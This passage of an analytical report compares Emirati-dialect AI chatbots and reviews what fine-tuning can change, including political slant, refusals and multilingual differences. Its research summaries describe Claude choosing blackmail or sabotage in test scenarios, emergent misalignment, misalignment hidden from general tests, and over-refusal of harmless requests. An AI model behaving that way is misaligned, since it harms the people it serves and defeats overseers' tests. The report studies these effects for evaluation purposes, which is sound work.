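Some of the January scores look wrong. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 57.29 per cent before its makers trained it to follow instructions and 26.00 per cent afterwards, no better than guessing. The scoring program probably failed to find the model's answers because the model reasoned at length before giving them. *Jais 3* warns that many Arabic tests handle reasoning models badly for this reason. The position of Jais 2 is also unclear, because the text of *Alyah* names Jais-2-70B as the best of the large models in one comparison, but the tables of scores leave out Jais 2.

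TII made both the test and the model, and Shaikha Alsuwaidi, Omar Alkaabi and Ahmed Alzubaidi are named as authors on both. They know which expressions the test covers and may well have collected training material from similar speakers and sources. This could raise the model's score even if the training data contained no test questions. An outside team could check whether it did by writing new questions with other Emiratis.

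The larger problem is that Alyah is multiple choice, so it measures only understanding. Falcon-Emirati's score of 84.83 per cent is therefore little evidence of whether it sounds like an Emirati, which would matter most in a chatbot for residents.

TII also released Falcon-ASR, a speech recognition model with 1.6 billion weights that transcribes Emirati, MSA, English and three other languages. WAM reported that it did better on Emirati speech than a model with 30 billion weights. This could matter as much as the chatbot, because people speak Emirati far more than they write it. Jais 3 also comes with a speech model. According to Emarat Al Youm, it identifies the speaker's dialect and writes English and French words in Latin letters when the speaker switches language.

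### How the options compare

The Falcon-Emirati, Jais 3 and OpenAI projects now all train an existing model further. They differ mainly in how good that model is, who owns it and how much of the effort goes into Emirati Arabic.

| | Falcon-Emirati | Jais 3 | OpenAI's version for the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Emirati | The main regional dialects | Emirati, according to Semafor |
| General ability | Limited by its size | Strong in the largest model | Probably the strongest |
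| Chips needed to hold one copy | 1 | 5 for the largest model | About 25, if it has 2 trillion weights |
| Who has the weights | TII | Anyone who downloads them | Presumably only OpenAI |
| Who can withdraw the model | TII | Nobody, after a download | OpenAI |

OpenAI's advantage is clearest in general ability. *Jais 3* describes its 375-billion-parameter model as competitive in Arabic with Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model from Anthropic. That is a very good result for a model anyone can download, but it implies that the best American models are still ahead. Falcon-Emirati is about one-fiftieth the size of the largest Jais 3, and smaller models can store fewer facts and tend to make more mistakes in long chains of reasoning.

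How much this matters depends on the question. Someone who asks what documents to bring for a passport renewal needs a short, correct answer, and a small model can give one if the service supplies the official instructions along with the question. A family that wants to transfer a business to a daughter living abroad may face inheritance, ownership and residence rules at once, and a small model is more likely to miss how one rule affects another.

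Government chatbots will increasingly have to carry out tasks, such as filling in a form or booking an appointment, as well as explain them. The survey found Arabic models well behind English ones at planning and working as agents, but it compared them with systems like GPT-4o and o1, which are now old. The Jais team designed Jais 3 to close this gap. Its models can use outside tools, search the web and produce documents while talking to the user in Arabic. It is still unclear whether any model does this reliably when the request is in dialect. *Jais 3* discusses two recent studies of tool use in Arabic, and neither tested it systematically across dialects.

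Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (2026), an outside comparison on formal Arabic, tests models including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3 on business tasks. In one part, the models answer legal questions either with the relevant statute provided or from memory. A test like this is useful for choosing a model to help civil servants, but it would not show whether residents find the chatbot's Emirati natural.

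The local models are much cheaper to run. At the prices used earlier, renting one chip for Falcon-Emirati would cost about $22,000 a year and renting five for the largest Jais 3 about $110,000, compared with roughly $550,000 for the assumed OpenAI model. A busy service would need several copies of any of these models, which would multiply the difference. Falcon-Emirati also needs far less computation per token. The saving disappears if officials have to correct a cheaper model's wrong answers.

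Controlling a model's weights gives a government options that a contract can't fully replace. TII can keep Falcon-Emirati unchanged for years, retrain it when a law changes, or run it on a network with no outside connection. Jais 3's developers have also released checkpoints from every stage of training, the training code and samples of the data, so another ministry or university could start from an earlier checkpoint and train it differently from there. If OpenAI retires the model that the UAE version is built on, the UAE will have to move to a new one even if the old one still works well.

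OpenAI's models can run in Emirati data centres, which keeps residents' questions inside the country. Government bodies can use Inception42's Seraj, which is based on GPT-4.1, on what Al Bayan calls a sovereign platform, run by the G42 company Core42. But OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-4.1, so the platform's customers control their own data but not the model.

The local models don't make the UAE independent either. Having the weights locally protects it more against decisions by OpenAI than against decisions by the US government. The American company Cerebras helped develop Jais, and the most advanced chips come from American companies and are subject to US export rules. If the US government stopped new sales, TII could keep using Falcon-Emirati on the chips it already has, but would find it hard to train a much larger successor.

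Other arrangements lie between the two. TahawulTech's *G42 launches OpenAI GPT-OSS globally on Core42’s AI Cloud* reported that Core42 already offers OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on its own cloud. Customers can host them inside the UAE, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Core42 Brings Open-Weight AI Models to UAE with Compass API*. G42 could tune one of these models for Emirati and keep the result permanently, without OpenAI's involvement. But they are smaller than OpenAI's leading models, and on an Arabic version of a standard test, cited in *Jais 3*, gpt-oss used tools less accurately when the instructions were in Arabic.

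HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, commissioned a whole model, humain-m3, from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). This gives HUMAIN a powerful Arabic model under its own name, but it depends on MiniMax for the expertise.

### Why use ChatGPT when the UAE has its own models?

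Issandr Amrani, who writes the blog The Arabist, shared the Semafor article and found it odd that the UAE was not relying on its own models, "even if they are not as advanced".

The government has used the local models. In 2023, the year TII released Falcon 40B and 180B, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement announced a pilot of Falcon models on TAMM, the emirate's public services platform. When Amrani wrote in February 2026, the UAE had Jais 2 and Falcon-H1 Arabic, but not yet Jais 3 or Falcon-Emirati. A ministry that wanted both good Emirati and strong reasoning had no local model that clearly offered both.

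Semafor did not report why the government chose ChatGPT, so any explanation is partly a guess. The most obvious reason is the quality of the model. OpenAI spends far more on its models than TII or MBZUAI can, and the UAE benefits from that spending by paying for a comparatively small adaptation. If OpenAI repeats the tuning for each new model, the Emirati version will improve along with the rest of ChatGPT. ChatGPT is also a finished product that many civil servants already know how to use, whereas a model such as Jais 3 needs people to build a service around it, keep it secure and fix it when it fails.

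Relations with the United States may have played a part. The UAE needs American approval for advanced chips, and a close partnership with OpenAI gives an American company a stake in the country's success. But no source links the chatbot to the chip negotiations.

The main argument for a local model is control. Faisal Al Bannai, the presidential adviser who heads the council that oversees TII, said at the launch of Falcon-Emirati that owning the technology gives the UAE the freedom to keep developing it and to set its own priorities. He was promoting the model, but his point is a good one for Emirati Arabic, which has so few native speakers that it will always be a tiny market for OpenAI. If OpenAI loses interest or changes its prices, the UAE will want its own people who can build such a model. TII can also correct mistakes that only Emiratis would notice, without waiting for a foreign supplier.

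For ordinary questions about public services, a local model would probably be good enough if native speakers find its Emirati convincing. The argument for ChatGPT is stronger for complicated cases and office work, much of which is in formal Arabic or English anyway. A government could sensibly use both, with Falcon-ASR transcribing a caller's Emirati, a small local model answering routine questions, and a larger model handling the difficult ones.

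G42 also has good commercial reasons to support both local models and OpenAI's. It helps to make Jais through Inception42 and is adapting ChatGPT with OpenAI. Its subsidiary Core42 sells access to Seraj and gpt-oss on the same platform, and G42 is a partner in the data centre that OpenAI will use in Abu Dhabi. G42 can earn money by supplying computing power no matter which model a ministry picks. But Falcon belongs to TII, not G42, so a ministry that chose Falcon-Emirati over the OpenAI version would be choosing one Abu Dhabi institution over another, as well as a local model over an American one.

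## What can fine-tuning change about a model's behaviour, and what can it not?

Fine-tuning most easily changes a model's tone and style. A couple of hundred examples can also shift its political answers. The model learns new facts more slowly, and learning them can damage what it already knows. A small set of examples rarely improves its reasoning. Controlling which answers change is often harder than changing them, because training on one subject can alter answers on others or fail to affect very similar cases. Nobody has published tests of the UAE version, so everything below about it is inferred from experiments on other models.

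### Dialect, tone and persona

The Moroccan and Saudi experiments suggest that dialect tuning works best when the model's pretraining data already included plenty of the dialect. Tone is easier to change than dialect because pretraining data includes a lot of chatty, formal and playful writing, but it is difficult to keep a new tone out of contexts where it isn't wanted.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a playful personality called Nerdy that ChatGPT users could choose. OpenAI rewarded answers in that style during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it later checked, the reward favoured answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" over other answers to the same problem. After GPT-5.1 came out, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin".

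The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in place, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit spread because answers from one round of training became examples in a later one. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. By analogy, an Emirati version could begin every reply with the same blessing if raters kept preferring replies that did.

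A persona is harder to train than a tone, since the model has to keep it up when a user pushes back. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) describes training a model with 27 billion weights to speak as a political party, so that it wrote "we will" instead of "the party proposes". Supervised fine-tuning gave it the party's style, but hostile questions could bring back its neutral, encyclopedic answers. The developers therefore added preference training, which marked the partisan answer as better than a neutral or opposing one. A chatbot that has to stay in Emirati when the user switches to formal Arabic would probably need preference training too.

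### Which topics a model declines

A refusal is one more kind of answer, so developers can train it with examples, as they would a dialect. The difficulty is deciding where the line falls, because people ask harmless questions about medicine, crime and law in much the same words as harmful ones. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) therefore measures two rates on Arabic prompts that people wrote:

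B = share of harmless prompts that the model refuses

H = share of harmful prompts that the model refuses

Suppose, with invented figures, that training raises the share of harmful requests a model refuses (H) from 80 to 95 per cent, and the share of ordinary requests it refuses (B) from 2 to 30 per cent. Refusing that many ordinary requests would make the model unsuitable for a government counter. In the study of five models that handle Arabic, the effect of standard safety training depended on the model, so developers have to measure both rates for each one.

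A model with a low refusal rate isn't necessarily unsafe. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested three Arabic models with 49,620 harmful prompts. Fanar 2 refused 69 per cent of the prompts, but an automatic judge rated 91 per cent of its responses safe. A model can also respond safely by redirecting the user or giving a harmless answer.

Examples of refusals may teach a model little on their own. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional situations where it could reach its goal through blackmail or sabotage. It took the unethical option 22 per cent of the time. They then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI in a very similar situation declined, and the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also included the AI's reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per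 cent. Including reasons might also help a government chatbot tell permitted questions from forbidden ones, though political restrictions are a different problem from blackmail.

Chinese models provide the best-known examples of political refusals. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of answers about Taiwan's sovereignty, found both "hard" censorship, where a model won't answer, and "soft" censorship, where it answers evasively. Soft censorship is harder for a user to notice because the reply is fluent and polite.

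The same study cites earlier research which found that DeepSeek's R1 avoided politically charged questions in several languages, as did smaller models trained on its answers. A developer who adapts someone else's model can therefore inherit refusals they didn't choose.

### Political stance

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, showed that a small amount of fine-tuning data can shift a model's politics. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective. The answers were dry and defensible, named no parties or politicians, and passed OpenAI's screening. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked it about subjects the set did not cover, such as criminal justice and the environment.

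A judge model scored the political lean of each answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The right-leaning set moved the average 0.186 to the right, and the left-leaning set moved it 0.168 to the left. More practical material had similar effects, with 62 answers about business and finance producing about three-quarters of the rightward shift and 50 answers about workplace policy producing 90 per cent of the leftward shift. Even the balanced set left the model somewhat to the right of the original GPT-4.1.

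Three other judge models, two of them from companies other than OpenAI, scored the answers nearly the same way, so the result doesn't depend on one judge model's political bias. The size of the effect varies with the test and the model. The differences were small on OpinionsQA, an outside set of survey questions, where the original model scored +0.05, the right-leaning one +0.01 and the left-leaning one +0.07. Google's Gemma-3-12B shifted by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

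Fine-tuning does not always shift a model's behaviour in a predictable direction. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) tested whether models fine-tuned to prefer coastal or southern teams would adopt the politics of those regions. Both models' political answers differed from the original model's, but in no clear partisan direction. The models also contradicted themselves more, so part of the change may have been noise.

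Further training on slanted reference works can reverse a model's political leaning. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model, debate simulated users and recorded how often they persuaded it. Left-wing users persuaded the original model more often, and further training on political text from Wikipedia did not change this pattern. Training on matched text from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, reversed it.

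A slant can also enter a model before anyone fine-tunes it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese web text for passages from news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64 per cent of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the text in the collection.

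The team then gave Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, further pretraining on scripted news, followed by ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 articles, its Chinese answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. After 64,000, it replied that China "is not an autocratic country". A version trained on the same number of general Chinese web pages still called China an autocracy. Post-training did not remove the slant in this experiment, but commercial developers use far more post-training and a different mix of text.

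China is an extreme case, but not the only one. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collects 118 million articles from state media and estimates that such articles make up as much as 17.8 per cent of the web text in Uyghur. Laws can also shape the data by discouraging people from writing. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites this as one reason for filtering Russian text by topic, because what remains online in Russian since the country tightened its restrictions on LGBT content in 2023 is disproportionately likely to reflect the state's view.

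OpenAI's starting model was presumably trained on Emirati state media, along with Saudi, Qatari and Egyptian outlets whose governments have often disagreed. Fine-tuning for the UAE would therefore start from a mixture of political positions, in proportions that nobody outside OpenAI knows.

It is unclear whether later training removes a slant or only hides it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compares a model before and after the training that makes it a balanced assistant. The researchers pushed each version's internal numbers in a partisan direction while it wrote. The earlier version produced partisan text, while the later one kept giving balanced descriptions. The researchers conclude that the partisan structure survives inside the model, partly because the push changed an internal partisanship score by the same amount in both versions. That equal change is weak evidence, because the score is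 calculated from the direction of the push and would have changed equally anyway. The difference in the text is better evidence, and it shows that later training can make a model's neutral tone quite robust.

### New facts

Fine-tuning is much worse at adding knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, simple questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They collected 170 answers to each question, and if none was right, they classed the fact as unknown to the model. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets with different proportions of known and unknown facts.

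The model learned to answer the questions about known facts quickly and the others slowly. As it learned the unknown facts, it began to get other questions wrong, including some it could have answered before. A simple formula described its accuracy on the test questions, in per cent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Suppose half the set is unknown. When the model has learned only the known half, the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65, or about 40.6 per cent. When it has learned everything, accuracy falls to 36.4 per cent. Stopping training early avoids most of this drop, but then the model hasn't learned the new facts.

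The worst case was a training set containing only facts the model did not know. With early stopping, the model still correctly answered 95.6 per cent of the questions it had previously known best, but this fell to 55.8 per cent after it had learned the whole set.

Later work has largely solved the forgetting, at least for small models. Guy Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known before fine-tuning. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights.

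| Method | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Train all the weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Train only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of the first row | About 91% |

Self-distillation keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in training and penalises the new version when its probabilities drift from the copy's. DPO uses a frozen copy in a similar way. Training only the attention layers, which compare each word with the earlier ones, let the model learn the format of the task without learning the facts. This could suit a dialect project whose examples contain facts the model doesn't need to memorise.

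Using an adapter alone did little to protect what the model already knew. Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA at several ranks, and accuracy on old facts stayed between 78 and 84 per cent. So if OpenAI's "new layers" are adapters, the original weights are unchanged, but the adapted model could still get questions wrong that the original would get right.

A model forgets mainly when the names in the new facts resemble names it already knows. After a model learned that an invented city, Bergadena, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the invented names with random codes, the model could learn a million new facts with almost no forgetting. Emirati examples would be full of names of districts, ministries and service centres, many of them similar to names the model already knows, so forgetting of this kind is a plausible risk.

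Ordinary training data does less harm than these lists of facts. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of requests and answers, standard fine-tuning left accuracy on old facts 7.4 points below its peak and 2.6 points below where it started. Self-distillation limited the drop from the peak to 1.7 points.

The form of the training text matters too. Kutasov and colleagues taught Claude about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, using either documents or conversations containing the same information. Claude recalled the information better and invented fewer answers when trained on the documents. The team thinks this is because models absorb facts from documents throughout pretraining, whereas questions and answers may teach them to make things up when someone asks about the subject. This is another reason to teach a model about the UAE through continued pretraining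 and reserve fine-tuning for the dialect.

### General reasoning ability

Fine-tuning on a small set of examples usually changes a model's reasoning ability very little. Most of the models that Graham and colleagues tuned scored within one percentage point of the original on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The exception dropped 16.2 points after training on 100 pseudoscientific answers about food safety, the only training set that was openly false. But GSM8K is in English and is easy for a model like GPT-4.1, so it might not show a decline on harder problems or in Arabic.

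Post-training can greatly improve reasoning, as the differences between the Claude Sonnet versions showed, but this takes large-scale reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Training on examples of good Emirati answers cannot replace that, though it can make a model seem more capable because the model follows requests better. In the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues on Alpaca, standard fine-tuning raised the share of answers that a judge preferred from 38.8 to 50.5 per cent, while the model's factual accuracy fell. An Emirati version of ChatGPT would most likely reason about as well as the model it started from.

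### How far does a change spread?

Training can fix the cases that developers test without changing much else, so a model could look safer than it is. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude on situations like those in a test lowered its misbehaviour score on that test but did not improve its results in separate automated audits.

They got better results from examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, which looked quite different from the test. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the original test as about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled that test, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was essential. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, misbehaviour on the test rose to 19 per cent.

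The effect of a set of examples also depends on the model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. The same Emirati examples could therefore have different side effects on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

A more serious problem can arise when fine-tuning changes behaviour beyond the task it was meant for. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI models to write insecure code, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of such answers at about 20 per cent for GPT-4o and 50 per cent for GPT-4.1. *Activation Steering for Aligned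 Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced the effect by training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

One explanation is that a model learns to answer every question as the sort of person who would give the training answers. Graham and colleagues found several signs of this. A model tuned on a music snob's opinions about classical music became more conservative on some subjects and more left-wing on the environment, as a snobbish professor might be. Models tuned on right-leaning economics chose "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" more often in questions about physical directions. This effect may be simple word association, though, because the choice between east and west did not change.

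Another reason is that broad changes may be easier to learn than narrow ones. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes this argument to Soligo and colleagues, who found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice changed internally in nearly the same direction.

A dialect project is unlikely to cause anything as dramatic, because polite answers about passports have little in common with insecure code or bad financial advice. But examples written by one narrow group, such as officials of a single ministry, could give the model that group's outlook as well as its Arabic. Using examples written by Emiratis of different ages, regions and occupations would reduce this risk and also help the model handle variation in the dialect.

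Mixing in general examples helps only partly. Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of ordinary assistant data to their economics sets. The right-leaning model then showed a clear shift in only 2 of 10 subject areas, but the left-leaning one still showed a clear shift in all 10, at about half the original size. According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing also hid misalignment from general tests while leaving it intact for prompts that resembled the training data. A good test of the UAE version would therefore include both questions very similar to its training examples and unrelated ones.

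Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. Graham and colleagues cite three studies in which models became less safe after training on almost any kind of data. The usual explanation is that training a model to be helpful makes it forget some of what it learned about when to refuse. Emirati examples about permits and fines could have this effect, because nearly all of them would show the chatbot complying. OpenAI could check for this by repeating its safety tests on the tuned model in English, MSA and Emirati.

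### Do answers differ between English, MSA and dialect?

A model's political answers can differ a good deal between languages. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language and had nine people compare them without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was about 50 per cent, as expected by chance. When a model judged the answers instead, the gap was larger for GPT-4o, the more capable model, than for GPT-3.5.

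The team found a similar pattern across 37 countries. Where the state had more control over the media, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's own language than in English. This is only a correlation, and the sample included no Arab countries because the study required at least 70 per cent of a language's speakers to live in one country. Arabic is spread across many countries, whose governments publish in the same formal language, so the result does not firmly predict how a model's answers about the UAE differ between Arabic and English.

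*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models in 14 languages and found that they leaned furthest towards the libertarian left in English. If the UAE project trains political answers only in Arabic, English-speaking residents might therefore get noticeably different answers than Arabic speakers.

The best evidence comparing MSA with dialect comes from safety tests. Abdelnasser and colleagues wrote each of their 8,270 harmful prompts in MSA and in five dialects, of which Saudi is the closest to Emirati. The table gives the percentage of responses that the judge rated unsafe or controversial, averaged over 11 kinds of harm.

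| Model | MSA | Saudi | Average of five dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 2 | 7.4 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Fanar 2 | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| Karnak 1 | 21.5 | 24.1 | 25.4 |

Safety differs much more between models than between varieties of Arabic. Dialect made Fanar and Karnak slightly less safe, while ALLaM's overall change was too small to distinguish from zero. Some categories changed more than the averages. ALLaM's rate of unsafe answers about intellectual property rose from 22.9 per cent in MSA to 34.9 per cent in Saudi dialect, but its answers about weapons became safer.

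These figures may understate the effect of real dialect, because Google's Gemini translated the prompts from MSA and native speakers checked only 120 of the Egyptian ones. *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) used prompts written by native speakers, though none in a Gulf dialect. It tested seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 500 of these prompts, and GPT-5.2 judged between 0.2 and 4.6 per cent of the responses unsafe. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human on only 77.7 per cent of a sample, and the human check suggested that the true rates are higher.

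None of these studies compares political answers in MSA and dialect. In the experiment with scripted Chinese news, the slant spread most strongly to languages that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese. Written Emirati shares most of its words with MSA, so a change to the model's political answers in one would probably carry over to the other more fully than to English.

### Weights, instructions and filters

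A chatbot may decline a question because of its weights, its written instructions, or intervention by a separate program. Users may see the same message in all three cases.

| | Where it acts | How a developer changes it | If someone runs the weights elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Inside the model | More training | The behaviour remains |
| Instructions | In text that the model reads before the user's message | Edit the text | The behaviour disappears unless the new operator adds the text |
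| Filters | In a program that checks the request or the answer | Change the program or its rules | The behaviour disappears |

The goblin habit illustrates the difference between the first two. OpenAI found its cause after it had begun training GPT-5.5, so the habit was already going into the weights. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the goblins. It also published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, so that users can restore the habit.

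Instructions may also have fewer side effects than training. When Graham and colleagues put five of their economics examples into the prompt of the original GPT-4.1, its answers on economics shifted nearly as much as if they had trained it. The right-leaning examples had little effect on its answers about other subjects. If the UAE wants particular wording on a few subjects, an instruction would therefore probably change the model's other answers less than fine-tuning would.

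A filter works outside the model. It can check the user's request before it reaches the model, check the finished answer, or check each token as the model generates it and stop the answer midway. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an example from DeepSeek's online service, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer when given prompts on 646 politically sensitive topics in early 2025. But R1's evasive replies also appear in models trained on its output, so at least some of that behaviour must come from the weights.

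Filters make mistakes, and they can perform worse in dialect. Zaghouani and colleagues trained a small Arabic language model to recognise harmful prompts. It scored 0.96 out of 1 for MSA but 0.85 for Moroccan. In the tests by Abdelnasser and colleagues, a ready-made filter called PolyGuard caught only 6.7 per cent of the responses that people had judged unsafe. A filter for the UAE version would need to be tested in Emirati, not only in MSA. Users can sometimes get around all of these restrictions, as Albergotti noted of AI models in general.

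If a model has open weights, researchers can separate the three causes by running it without the company's instructions and filters. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT. If the UAE version declined a political question, users couldn't tell whether OpenAI had trained it to do so or had added a rule that could be quickly removed.

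## Could the UAE version carry the government's political line?

Under OpenAI's published rules, a ChatGPT made for a government could carry that government's political line if the customer's instructions called for it and OpenAI did not consider it large-scale manipulation. The rules bar the ordinary ChatGPT from doing this, but OpenAI's strongest promises about balance cover only the products it offers directly to consumers, and the UAE version is probably not one of them. There is no public evidence that the UAE version has a political slant, and the report that one was hoped for relies on a single unnamed source.

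### What OpenAI promised

In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offered partner governments help with data centres and a customised ChatGPT for their citizens (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI planned ten projects for the first phase, in coordination with the US government. The UAE became the first partner later that month, with the Stargate data centre.

The programme is meant to spread "democratic AI", which OpenAI says includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The UAE is a monarchy that does not allow political parties, so a chatbot that promoted its rulers' views would be hard to reconcile with that aim. But the announcement did not rule out any form of government.

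In its localization statement of 6 February 2026, OpenAI made two sets of promises. The first covers every deployment and rules out uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and large-scale manipulation. The second covers only products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localization of these products may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, it promises to tell the user in each response what kind of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. OpenAI also promises to identify anything it adds.

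Only the introduction to the list limits the sentence about facts and balance to consumer products, so anyone who saw that sentence quoted alone would assume that it also protected users of the government version. The statement does not mention the UAE.

### Which rules would apply to a government version?

The detailed rules are in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025 gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Users can override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction, and so can developers, the customers who build services on OpenAI's models. Guidelines are weaker still, because the context of a conversation can be enough to override them.

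| Rule in the October 2025 Spec | Level | Could a government customer override it? |
|---|---|---|
| No persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Red-line principle | No |
| No political manipulation aimed at particular people or groups | Root | No |
| Follow local law, and disclose what it removes | System | No, only OpenAI could |
| Present information objectively | User | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
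| Do not mislead, including by omission | User | Yes, with an explicit instruction |
| Treat no topic as off limits | Guideline | Yes |

For its consumer products, OpenAI promises that localization will never override anything above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". This protects objectivity and honesty in the ordinary ChatGPT, but not the guideline that no topic is off limits. OpenAI illustrates that guideline with a question about Tiananmen Square. The model should describe the protests and massacre of 1989, not change the subject or praise the square's heritage. Read literally, the promise would let a localized ChatGPT decline such a question, though the rules on honesty would still forbid a misleading answer.

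OpenAI encourages, but does not require, organisations with ChatGPT subscriptions and developers who use its models to follow the consumer principles. The UAE version would probably come under this policy. It is likely to be an organisation's subscription if civil servants use it, and G42 may well be the developer of the service if residents do. The contract could set stricter terms, but neither company has published it. OpenAI's answer to the lack of a requirement is that anyone can still use the consumer product, which Albergotti reported will stay available in the UAE.

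In one example in the Spec, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the approved response is "No", followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. By the same logic, a ministry could have a chatbot defend the UAE's foreign policy to people who think they are getting a neutral answer.

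A ministry's freedom would still have limits. The passage on objectivity warns against customization that introduces biases or omissions "where objectivity is expected", and gives consumer ChatGPT as the main case, though not the only one. People who ask an official service a question probably expect facts, so this passage is the text's best argument against a political line in the UAE version. OpenAI's usage policies also forbid some kinds of intentional deception.

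The ban on political manipulation would matter less because it allows political content for a broad audience. An answer favourable to the government would probably be allowed if every user got the same one, but not if it exploited a user's age or religion. The red line against large-scale manipulation could cover more, but the Spec doesn't define the term, so OpenAI would decide what counts.

The rules are also more tolerant of a political instruction than of political fine-tuning. Customers can override objectivity with an explicit instruction, but if OpenAI trained a slant into the weights, so that it appeared without any instruction, the model would be breaking the objectivity rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends explicit instructions on the ground that they keep the override transparent. It is transparent to the person who writes the instruction, but not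 to a resident who can't see it.

OpenAI has revised the Spec three times since October 2025. The revisions of December 2025 and August 2026 mostly concerned teenagers and the handling of false premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The third, on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these values, starting with faithfulness to human intent.

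Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with the previous one and found that the red-line principles were the same, the order of authority was essentially unchanged, and users could still explicitly override user-level rules. OpenAI's note on the revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, does not mention any change to the rule on local law.

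Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported a new Model Spec default on following relevant social norms. In an Emirati chatbot, this could mean greeting people properly before getting to the point. A customer might also stretch this rule about manners to cover politics, citing it as a reason to avoid criticising the country's rulers.

### What does Emirati law restrict?

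The main law on online speech is Federal Decree-Law No. 34 of 2021 on countering rumours and cybercrimes. Article 52 makes it a crime to use the internet to spread false news, or misleading rumours that contradict official announcements. The penalty is at least a year in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 dirhams (about $27,000). Both minimums double if the false news stirs up public opinion against the authorities or spreads during an epidemic, crisis or disaster.

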